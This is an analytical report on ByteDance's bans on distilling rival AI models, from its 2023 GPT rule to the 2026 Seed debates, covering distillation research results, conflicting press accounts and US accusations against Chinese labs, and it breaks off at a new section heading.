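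OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way. It would have had little to gain from announcing that a customer had done nothing wrong. If it found a violation, it could have closed a small account without telling anyone, and a public dispute would have involved ByteDance's much larger business with Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner at the time. OpenAI remained worried about the Azure route. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* reports that OpenAI complained privately that Microsoft wasn't doing enough to stop Chinese companies from distilling OpenAI's models, but doesn't say whether the complaint was about ByteDance in particular or included it at all.

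OpenAI's public accusations of distillation were against other companies. Hu writes that it named DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it accused Moonshot in September. This is mildly favourable to ByteDance's later record but has little bearing on 2023, since a company complaining to Congress about current rivals has no particular reason to mention an account it suspended years before.

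When ByteDance's ban became news in 2026, the coverage largely omitted the affair. Pekingnology's account closely follows ByteDance's December statement but leaves out Heath's article and the suspension that prompted the statement.

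## What distillation could do in 2023 and by 2025

The headline shown for The Next Web's article in search results and on social media says ByteDance banned distillation "before it was useful". The article itself says only that refusing to distill became politically useful years later. But the headline can also be read as saying that the technique was not yet useful when ByteDance banned it, a claim that can be checked against experiments from 2023 onwards.

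### Chatbots for a few hundred dollars

By April 2023, distilling OpenAI's models already looked cheap. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described in *Alpaca* how they had made a chatbot at Stanford for less than $600. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had trained to continue text. They took 175 instructions that people had written and answered, gave them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples, and had it write more until they had 52,000. That cost under $500, or about a cent each. Training LLaMA on these took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

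LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and four other universities, got its data for free by collecting about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. It then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for about $300. A ByteDance engineer who did the same a month later would have broken the April rule without sending OpenAI any requests.

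To test Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 mark answers to 80 questions, each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and LMSYS advertised it as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, while calling the test "fun and non-scientific". The marking was generous. In a separate comparison with Vicuna, plain LLaMA, which had no training as a chatbot, got 513 points, an average of 6.4 out of ten. Vicuna could therefore score 92% of ChatGPT's total and still be much less capable. LMSYS also found that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 was poor at marking answers in those areas.

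ByteDance's engineers were experimenting with GPT and a small model of their own in those months, so they almost certainly knew about Alpaca and Vicuna, which showed how tempting distillation was. Alpaca also drew attention to OpenAI's terms, because Taori and colleagues gave the terms' ban on competing models as one reason for prohibiting commercial use. ByteDance hasn't said whether any of this prompted its rule.

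According to Hu, Microsoft went further in June 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that it trained on GPT-4's full chains of reasoning. Hu recalls that the open-source community celebrated all three models as milestones and that nobody called Stanford an attacker.

### Style without the ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such copies were as good as they looked. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 300,000 to 150 million tokens of data. Most of it was ChatGPT output that people had posted online: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

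In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes worse. Adding more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

Scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine, show both the failure and an exception to it. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

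| What the model trained on | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix made both models worse. The narrow set, though far smaller, closed 36% of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and 64% of the larger model's. Imitation could therefore teach a particular task quite well in 2023, but it didn't give a weak model ChatGPT's full range of abilities.

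Training on the broad mix did transfer style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after it. That was close to the limit, since two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question agreed in this respect only 83% of the time. LLaMA's answers also sounded authoritative 98% of the time, up from 57%. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject had little besides style to judge by.

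It makes sense that style transfers before facts. Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. In a set of 100,000 ChatGPT answers, every answer shows how ChatGPT writes, but perhaps one mentions Dodoma. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in its initial training on raw text, and that later training mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Training it to repeat facts it hasn't learned may even teach it to guess.

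The study is less discouraging for a company like ByteDance than for a university. The largest student model it tested had 13 billion parameters, whereas Project Seed's model reportedly had about 200 billion. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation worked very well for developers who already had a strong base model and wanted to avoid paying for annotation. ByteDance later admitted to using GPT in this way. They also tried only plain training on ChatGPT's text, and left open whether training on ChatGPT's scores might have worked better.

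### Training on reasoning traces

The case for distillation became much stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then distilled R1 into six smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, by training them on 800,000 examples generated with R1. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepSeek with first showing that distillation could make small models much better at reasoning, although Orca had tried something similar in 2023.

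The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
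| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. It was well behind GPT-4o on the science questions, which require knowledge as well as reasoning. The limit that Gudibande and colleagues found for facts remained, but distillation could now pass on a way of working through a problem, which the imitation models of 2023 had mostly failed to learn.

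A student model learns more from a reasoning trace than from a final answer because the trace breaks the problem into small steps that the student can imitate. For example, 67 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, but a student that trains only on "67" learns little it could apply to another question. In a trace, the teacher model might add the 50 multiples of 2 and the 33 multiples of 3 to get 83, then subtract the 16 multiples of 6, which were counted twice, to get 67. It might then test the method on the numbers from 1 to 12, which are easy to list. Checking for double counting works just as well with other divisors, such as 5 and 7.

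A reasoning trace also gives the student far more to learn from than a final answer does. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, whereas R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. Each of those tokens adds a term to the student's loss. DeepSeek adds that people tend to leave checking and reconsidering out of the answers they write, so a student trained on those answers lacks examples of how to recover from a mistake.

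Later experiments support the idea that the trace itself matters. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size and nearly the same accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. That teacher's student scored 56.9%, about two points less than the other teacher's student. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced the sentences in distilled models' reasoning to their likely origin. Sentences typical of the teacher were especially common early in the reasoning and correlated with correct answers. Distillation also brought out patterns that the student already had, which were not always helpful. The study covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the correlation doesn't show that the teacher's sentences caused the correct answers.

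### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved 72.6% and scored higher on every other benchmark.

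The arithmetic of reinforcement learning helps to explain the difference. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage, which determines how far training raises or lowers its probability, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the whole group. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

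In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance and will learn nothing from nearly all its attempts. A teacher's trace gives the weaker model a complete successful attempt straight away. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

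Large models don't have this problem to the same degree. Reinforcement learning alone took DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. ByteDance could afford to train large models, so it had a way to teach them to reason without anyone else's traces, although it would have to build the training system and pay for the computing itself.

The comparison on the 32-billion-parameter models leaves out what R1 cost. A lab that distills a rival's model avoids that cost but may get worse training data. DeepSeek had full access to R1's traces and could choose which to keep. OpenAI doesn't show its models' traces by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, as Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. R1's traces were open to everyone, so any lab could use R1 as a teacher from January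 2025. R1 was not entirely free of OpenAI's influence, however. DeepSeek acknowledges that it trained R1's base model on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, though it denies adding such text on purpose.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. All six student models scored below R1 on every benchmark they shared. DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning after distillation, though it expected that this would have raised their scores considerably, so they might have been able to catch up.

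### How much a strong teacher adds

A better teacher usually makes a better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with under a billion parameters to summarise articles, using either a reasoning teacher or a non-reasoning teacher of the same size. The reasoning teacher scored 88.6 on the study's checklist and the other scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, so the gap between the students was nearly as large as the 20-point gap between the teachers. Compared with no distillation, the reasoning teacher added 18.7 points and the other added almost nothing. Even the better student scored 13.5 points below its teacher.

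In *UniSD* (2026), too, students gained only part of the advantage of teachers about four and a half times their size. When a 32-billion-parameter model scored the student's answers token by token, the student did worse on all four benchmarks than it did with the researchers' own self-distillation method. The researchers had an interest in making their method look good, but the result at least shows that a stronger outside teacher isn't always the better choice.

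The strongest available teacher is not always the best. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. R1 was a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Teachers from an unrelated model family also often did badly, probably because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that very small students can't follow a large model's reasoning. A student with 0.6 billion parameters got a more useful training signal from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution than from an outside teacher. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher was best on one of the benchmarks.

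These studies mostly use student models that are tiny by ByteDance's standards, and it isn't clear how far their findings apply to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, describes the same problem at a larger scale: developers of open reasoning models struggle to switch to the strongest teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

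### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Later work found ways for a distilled model to surpass its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues had thought that the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit on the student's, which is a sensible expectation if the student only imitates. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to turn several copies of one model into specialists in different domains, such as mathematics and programming. They then distilled the specialists back into the original model, which outperformed them.

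Ordinary distillation of this kind moves the student as far as the specialist has moved, but the researchers multiplied that movement by a factor greater than 1. If training had doubled the odds that a specialist takes one step in a proof rather than another, a factor of 2 would mean training the student to quadruple the original odds. The student surpasses the specialist if the specialist was moving in the right direction but hadn't gone far enough.

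Commercial models may have done something similar. Lambert points to a period when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. But in both examples, the teachers and the student came from the same developer. The specialists in *Learning beyond Teacher* were the student itself after reinforcement learning. A lab that copies a rival's answers doesn't get the rival's training system, and would need its own to go further.

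That is the main reason Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. A developer can start a model off in a field where it is weak by using a rival's answers, typically to around a million prompts. The model then has to learn from its own attempts during a long period of reinforcement learning, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls data from the best models a fantastic way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese labs' progress.

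The quantities can still be large enough to matter. Anthropic accused Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude between them. Lambert estimated that these could total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, allegedly made only 150,000 exchanges, and concludes that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to models near the frontier. No published experiment has trained two such models that differed only in whether they used a rival's outputs, and running one would be expensive.

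### How far the headline holds

In April 2023, distillation was already useful for teaching a base model to answer like a chatbot, at about a cent per example. ByteDance had used GPT's answers to save work on annotation. Distillation was much less useful for closing the gap in ability between a weak model and a strong one, which is probably what most people would now take the headline to mean.

ByteDance also had less to gain from cheap data than a university did. Paying annotators $5 for each of 52,000 examples would have cost $260,000, a great deal for Taori and colleagues but very little for a company of ByteDance's size. Following the rule was therefore fairly cheap in 2023. But the rule isn't evidence that ByteDance knew distillation's limits, because the imitation study came out a month later. In April the best-known evidence was Alpaca's tie with its teacher and Vicuna's 90%, which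 made distillation look more powerful than it was.

By 2025, a lab that refused to distill was giving up more than it would have in 2023, particularly if its models were behind in reasoning. But the April 2023 rule, as ByteDance described it, did not prohibit its engineers from training on R1's traces.

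## Seed's debates over distillation, January 2025 to July 2026

People at ByteDance kept arguing about distillation after the April 2023 rule. In August 2026, Luo Yihang reported in the Chinese technology outlet Guixingren (硅星人, which Pekingnology spells Guixinren) that Seed had held at least three major debates over distillation since the start of 2025. Pekingnology summarises the report in English, and Hu retells it in Chinese. Hu warns that the account of the three debates comes from a single outlet and that outsiders can't check it, though nothing in the details contradicts known events.

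Other sources support only part of the story. Yang reports that, according to ByteDance employees, Seed had long argued about distillation, and the argument flared up whenever a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model. That fits two of Luo's three triggers, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zhu's December 2026 speech confirms that ByteDance discussed distillation internally, but not how often or what anyone proposed.

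### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

In December 2024, Seed's staff believed that, by their own standard, they had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Then DeepSeek released R1. Zhang Chi, who joined Seed early in 2025 and left about a year later, told Chang Che in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that after the release the whole department was trying to get reinforcement learning to work and to build its own reasoning model.

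According to Luo, some researchers thought Seed had as much talent, computing power and research ability as DeepSeek, yet it had no language model that reasoned as well. People in the industry were guessing that DeepSeek had trained on answers from American models. Nobody has established that, but it gave the researchers an argument that if a competitor had gained so much this way, Seed should not refuse to do the same.

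They proposed adding answers from leading closed American models to Seed's training data. ByteDance would keep its own pretraining system and use the answers as a supplement to fix weaknesses that users could already see. The company rejected the proposal.

The proposal might not have broken the April 2023 rule, which covered only GPT. Either the researchers also wanted GPT's answers, or ByteDance had come to treat the rule as a ban on distilling closed rival models in general.

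Pekingnology and Hu both write that the researchers asked to distill American models, which is also a little surprising, since anyone could collect R1's reasoning traces while OpenAI hid its own. Gao implies that the proposed teacher was R1, writing that Zhang Yiming refused because he wanted Seed to learn how to think instead of imitating R1's rambling. But Gao takes the three debates from published reports, so this version is probably a loose retelling.

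### Data in place of chips, around the end of 2025

Researchers raised distillation again as American labs installed large numbers of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying. ByteDance had trained its successful video model, Seedance 2.0, on large numbers of H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. An H20 has a fraction of the training performance of a B200, a Blackwell chip.

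Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for the missing chips. As Hu puts it, a rival has already done the computing that produced its finished reasoning, so a lab that can't buy the chips can still collect the reasoning.

Suppose Seed's model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and writes 9,000 tokens per attempt. It would write 9 million tokens for each correct solution it could learn from. A rival's model that solves the problem half the time would need two attempts on average, or 18,000 tokens, which is 500 times fewer. If the rival's model is closed, those attempts also run on the rival's chips, and Seed could save its own chips for methods that had already proved effective elsewhere. However, distillation saves nothing on problems that the rival's model can't solve either, and Seed would still have to pretrain its large models itself.

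Zhang Chi's interview supports the idea that Seed was short of computing power, though Zhang didn't mention a debate over distillation. Zhang thought ByteDance could complete a full round of training in about half a year, compared with a rumoured three months at Google. The most important teams, such as pretraining and post-training, got the fastest chips, while other teams used H20s.

The view that Seed should distill "if all else fails" now had much broader support and, Hu writes, was becoming a consensus. ByteDance had shown with Seedance that it could compete with the best in video, which made its weaker position in language harder to accept. Top management again withheld approval. Gao presents heavier investment as the company's alternative, with more than 200 billion yuan for AI infrastructure in 2026 and new data centres in Ulanqab and Huailai.

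The retellings are more reliable on the outline of the story than on its details, some of which can't be right. Hu lists Claude 4.8 among the American models that alarmed Seed's researchers, but the same column dates the release of Claude Opus 4.8 to May 2026, months after this debate.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weight compromise, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 was in the same broad range as the leading closed American models in coding, tool use, research and other complex tasks, and Moonshot had built it with far less money and computing power than ByteDance had. Seed's researchers then proposed using frontier models' outputs systematically, by generating large volumes of reasoning traces, code, examples of tool use and answers to complex tasks. This was a much bigger request than the supplement of early 2025.

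Zhu later conceded the researchers' main point. In the speech that 王 reproduces, Zhu said that distillation is the easiest choice for a company that wants to release a fairly strong model within a few months. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu also admitted that ByteDance could suffer badly if it insisted on developing its own technology and fell behind.

This time some people at Seed proposed a compromise of distilling only open-weight models. Seed could run K3 on its own servers, so it wouldn't need to open large numbers of accounts or get around regional blocks. The legal risk would usually be smaller than with a closed model. Hu calls the remaining risk close to zero, but that slightly understates it, because on 22 July the White House publicly accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make K3.

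Zhang rejected the compromise and ruled out both closed and open-weight teacher models. He argued that Seed could accept being behind for a while but should not catch up by training on a competitor's capabilities. The compromise had addressed most of the objections about contracts and accounts, but it could not address his objection to learning from rivals at all.

The third debate must have been short. Gao wrote on 7 August that the meeting at which Zhang spoke had taken place about two weeks earlier. That leaves little more than a week between K3's release and the meeting.

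### Who refused the first two proposals

The accounts agree that Zhang made the third decision. They disagree about the other two:

| Account | January 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pekingnology, 6 August | No name | Top management | Zhang |
| Gao, 7 August | Zhang | Zhang | Zhang |
| 钛媒体, 15 August | Zhang | Zhang | Zhang |
| Hu, 17 August | No name, but Hu infers Zhang | Top management | Zhang |

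Pekingnology follows Luo's report most closely, so its version deserves the most weight. Gao and 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) recast the story as three personal refusals by the founder without citing a source. 钛媒体, a Chinese business site, also describes people in the meeting room clenching their fists, again without a source.

Hu points out that the reports don't name the person who refused the first proposal. The column infers that it was Zhang, because he was already sitting in on Seed's technical reviews and the question was too important for middle managers. But 钛媒体 writes that Zhang only began attending these reviews regularly and giving half his energy to Seed in the second half of 2025. If so, the inference is much more plausible for the second debate than for the first.

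"Top management" could mean Zhang, Liang Rubo or both. Luo also reports that Zhang told the Seed team several times that it could fall behind temporarily but must not distill, which suggests he had taken a position before July 2026. He probably supported at least the second refusal, but the evidence that he personally made the first is weak.

### What Zhang said at the July meeting

The evidence for the meeting is much better. The Information's *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models* made the meeting public, based on accounts from two ByteDance employees who, according to Hu, had both attended. Other leaders first explained to Seed's staff why the company would not use distillation to get ahead. Zhang then said that ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", but did not explain what those goals were.

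On 6 August The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, published another remark from the meeting, obtained from people inside ByteDance. Zhang said that developing models requires "long-termism and delayed gratification", in Reuters's translation, and warned against using other companies' answers to gain a temporary place in the rankings. The Paper also reported that Zhang thinks distillation interferes with real long-term breakthroughs.

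The remark about rankings conflicted with how Seed had been judging its staff. Zhang Chi recalled that team leaders focused on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that failing to match the top score could hurt a researcher's later evaluations. This gave researchers a good reason to want a rival's answers, which can raise a benchmark score within weeks. Zhang was asking staff to give up a method that would have helped many of them meet their targets.

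The articles are not all independent. *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (Luo Yidan 罗亦丹, 2026), a Beijing News report from the same day, has almost the same sentences as The Paper's report and also credits a ByteDance insider. Both reporters probably received the same text. The Paper's lines about short-term gains, Zhang's rare appearances and the recurring debate also closely match The Information's report from the day before.

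That still leaves the two employees and at least one other insider. Luo Yihang's sources confirmed the words about short-term gains. Liang used the phrase "delayed gratification" on 6 August too, when he explained ByteDance's approach to all its staff. The Chinese reports may therefore have come from someone ByteDance had authorised to pass on its message.

### The 2026 policy

After the meeting, Seed introduced a more explicit internal policy against distilling open-weight models, including K3, according to Luo's report. Researchers may not use any rival's model as a teacher, whether closed or open-weight, but may still distill ByteDance's own. The Paper and the Beijing News also describe a strict ban on distilling open-weight models but give no starting date. "More explicit" suggests that a looser prohibition was already in place.

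ByteDance enforces the policy with API-related checks and other methods for tracing suspected distillation, but none of the reports explains how these work. A check on what ByteDance buys from OpenAI or Microsoft would miss an open-weight model that Seed runs on its own servers. However, engineers usually reach a large shared model through an internal API, and the company can log those calls. To catch someone who downloaded the parameters and ran the model directly, ByteDance would also have to monitor downloads and the jobs running on its chips.

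A call to a rival's model doesn't prove distillation either. Zhang Chi said that some of ByteDance's international divisions could use Cursor, a programming tool that gives access to Claude. To tell a programmer asking for help from a researcher collecting training data, the company would need to check how many calls were made, what they contained and where the answers went.

With an open-weight model, ByteDance could also test its training data better than it could in 2023. Its similarity test then compared texts, whereas K3's parameters let a tester calculate how likely K3 would have been to write a particular answer. One simple score compares K3's probability for each token with that of Seed's own model:

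$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_K(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{P_S(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

Here $P_K$ is the probability from K3 and $P_S$ is the probability from Seed's model. If K3 gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.8 and Seed's model gives each one 0.6, the score is 0.29. An answer to which both models give the same probability scores 0. A high average over thousands of answers from one source would be good grounds for suspicion. However, rewording the answers would lower the average, and another model with a similar style to K3's could also produce a high score. ByteDance hasn't said whether it uses such a test.

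The two rules differ in more than the number of models they cover:

| | April 2023 rule | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher covered | GPT | All rival models, closed or open-weight |
| Use covered | GPT-generated data in training sets; evaluation allowed | Use of a rival's model as a teacher; no mention of evaluation |
| Named decision-maker | The model team, according to ByteDance; Zhang, according to The Next Web in 2026 | Zhang, who rejected the open-weight compromise before Seed issued the policy |
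| Enforcement | Check on GPT API calls; similarity test in September 2023 | API-related checks and other methods of tracing distillation |
| Source | ByteDance's statements to journalists | Anonymous insiders |

The change from "data" to "teacher" may matter as much as the longer list of models. Seed could have its own model write an answer, use K3's probabilities to score every token, and then train the model to write the tokens that K3 rates as more likely. A ban on using K3 as a teacher would forbid this, but a rule worded like the one from April 2023 might allow it even if it named K3, because no text by K3 would enter the training data.

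The wording of the 2026 policy isn't public, however, and "teacher" is Pekingnology's English for what Luo's sources described. The reports don't say whether Seed may still test its models against rivals' models, although without such tests it would have trouble telling how far behind it was. They also don't say what Seed must do when its web crawlers collect K3's answers by accident.

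## The August 2026 reports and the dispute over ByteDance's motive

The July meeting became public on 5 August 2026. By the end of the next day, one newsletter had linked Zhang's ban to 2023, and reporters disagreed about whether ByteDance had acted to protect TikTok or to benefit its research. The 2023 date limits what the original motive could have been.

### How the 2023 date became attached to Zhang

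Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu's article in The Information covered the July meeting. Sunil (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won’t rely on AI distillation*, summarised it the same day, and Yang and Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) did so on 6 August. None of the three summaries mentions 2023. An earlier ban would have been one of the most interesting facts in the article, so Osawa and Liu almost certainly didn't report one.

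The 2023 date came from Luo's report in Guixingren on 6 August. In the body of its English summary, Pekingnology applies that date to the model team's instruction to keep GPT-generated material out of the training data, which matches what ByteDance said in December 2023. The headline describes a broader ban on distilling rival AI models that "dates back to 2023", and the opening sentence adds that the restrictions show how long Zhang, ByteDance's founder, has opposed distillation.

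Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) appeared that evening. It says in one sentence that the founder forbade researchers to distill rival models and in the next, crediting Pekingnology, that the policy reportedly dates to 2023. Each sentence has a source, but together they imply that the founder's ban and the 2023 policy are the same.

The Next Web then stated outright that Zhang "reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival AI models in 2023", and credited the ban to The Information. The article was probably based on Semafor's item, since both describe guidelines that sparked "intense debate" at ByteDance, say that smaller Chinese labs have surpassed its best models, and cite the same remark from The Economist about convergence between American and Chinese models. The Next Web's article is therefore not independent evidence that Zhang took any action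 in 2023.

| Account | What it dates to 2023 | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, December 2023 | Keeping GPT-generated data out of training sets | The model team |
| The Information, 5 August 2026, as summarised by Sunil, Yang and Shopifreaks | Nothing | Zhang, speaking in July 2026 |
| Pekingnology, 6 August, body of the article | Keeping GPT-generated material out of training data | The model team |
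| Pekingnology, headline and opening | A ban on distilling rival models | ByteDance, with Zhang's opposition as the background |
| Semafor, 6 August | "The policy" | Zhang, by implication |
| The Next Web, August | A ban on distilling rival models | Zhang |

The TikTok motive also changed in the retelling. The Information, as quoted by Pekingnology, called ByteDance's "complicated history with the U.S. government" over TikTok one reason for the decision, citing people close to the company. Sunil likewise wrote that the history partly influenced the decision. In Shopifreaks' version, two employees who were at the meeting traced the reasoning back to TikTok, and the headline presents keeping Washington away from TikTok as the purpose of the ban. Hess (2026) also put the motive in the headline, *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny*. Yang's Chinese summary doesn't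 mention TikTok.

It isn't clear whether the "people close to the company" were the two employees. If they were, they may have been guessing, since they had heard Zhang decline to explain his long-term goals. People who hadn't attended could have known either more or less about the decision.

### American accusations and threats

Anthropic made its first accusation on 23 February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. In June, according to Hu, it wrote to the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign, accusing Alibaba's Qwen team of holding 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in 44 days. That is about 655,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a single programmer could easily send. Anthropic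 would therefore have had to spot what the accounts had in common. Alibaba responded in late June that it doesn't train its models on the outputs of proprietary ones.

The White House took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that models built this way may lose their abilities as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

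On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 into Kimi K3. According to Hu, no senior American official had previously tied a Chinese lab to a specific model. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that kept changing its route to Claude to avoid detection, and had used Nvidia servers in Thailand of a type that American rules bar from export to China. Within hours the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of imposing financial sanctions and adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. Beijing accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*.

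The release dates are a problem for the charge against Moonshot. Fable 5 became publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Hu cites Lambert and Hancock, of the Laude Institute, who both said publicly that the charge made no technical sense. Nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in 15 days. Moonshot could perhaps have added Fable's answers in a last round of post-training, but Kratsios claimed much more than that.

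ByteDance had more to lose from such threats than Moonshot did. It earns money abroad, buys American chips where the export rules allow it, and is reportedly Microsoft's largest AI customer. Zhang spoke to Seed's staff in late July, probably within days of Bessent's warning, so he could easily have been thinking about the threats.

### ByteDance's absence from the lists

ByteDance was one of several Chinese AI developers that Anthropic had not accused by August. Sunil and Pekingnology both list the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their lists also omit the start-up StepFun, as well as Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, which both develop language models. The Next Web's headline is therefore wrong to call ByteDance "the one Chinese lab Anthropic did not accuse". The article's text says "major Chinese lab", which is easier to defend,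 but only if Tencent and Baidu don't count as major labs. Semafor correctly wrote that ByteDance was not among the accused firms.

ByteDance is also not among the six companies that the American security agencies named on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) gives the same six. StepFun had not been on Anthropic's list, so the agencies were evidently not just repeating Anthropic.

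The omission is weak evidence in ByteDance's favour. The agencies introduce their list with "including", so it may not be complete, and they describe distillation as the strategy of China's AI sector in general. They also say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Anthropic sees only the traffic to Claude, so it couldn't tell if ByteDance trained on answers from the OpenAI models it buys through Microsoft.

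### TikTok as a reason

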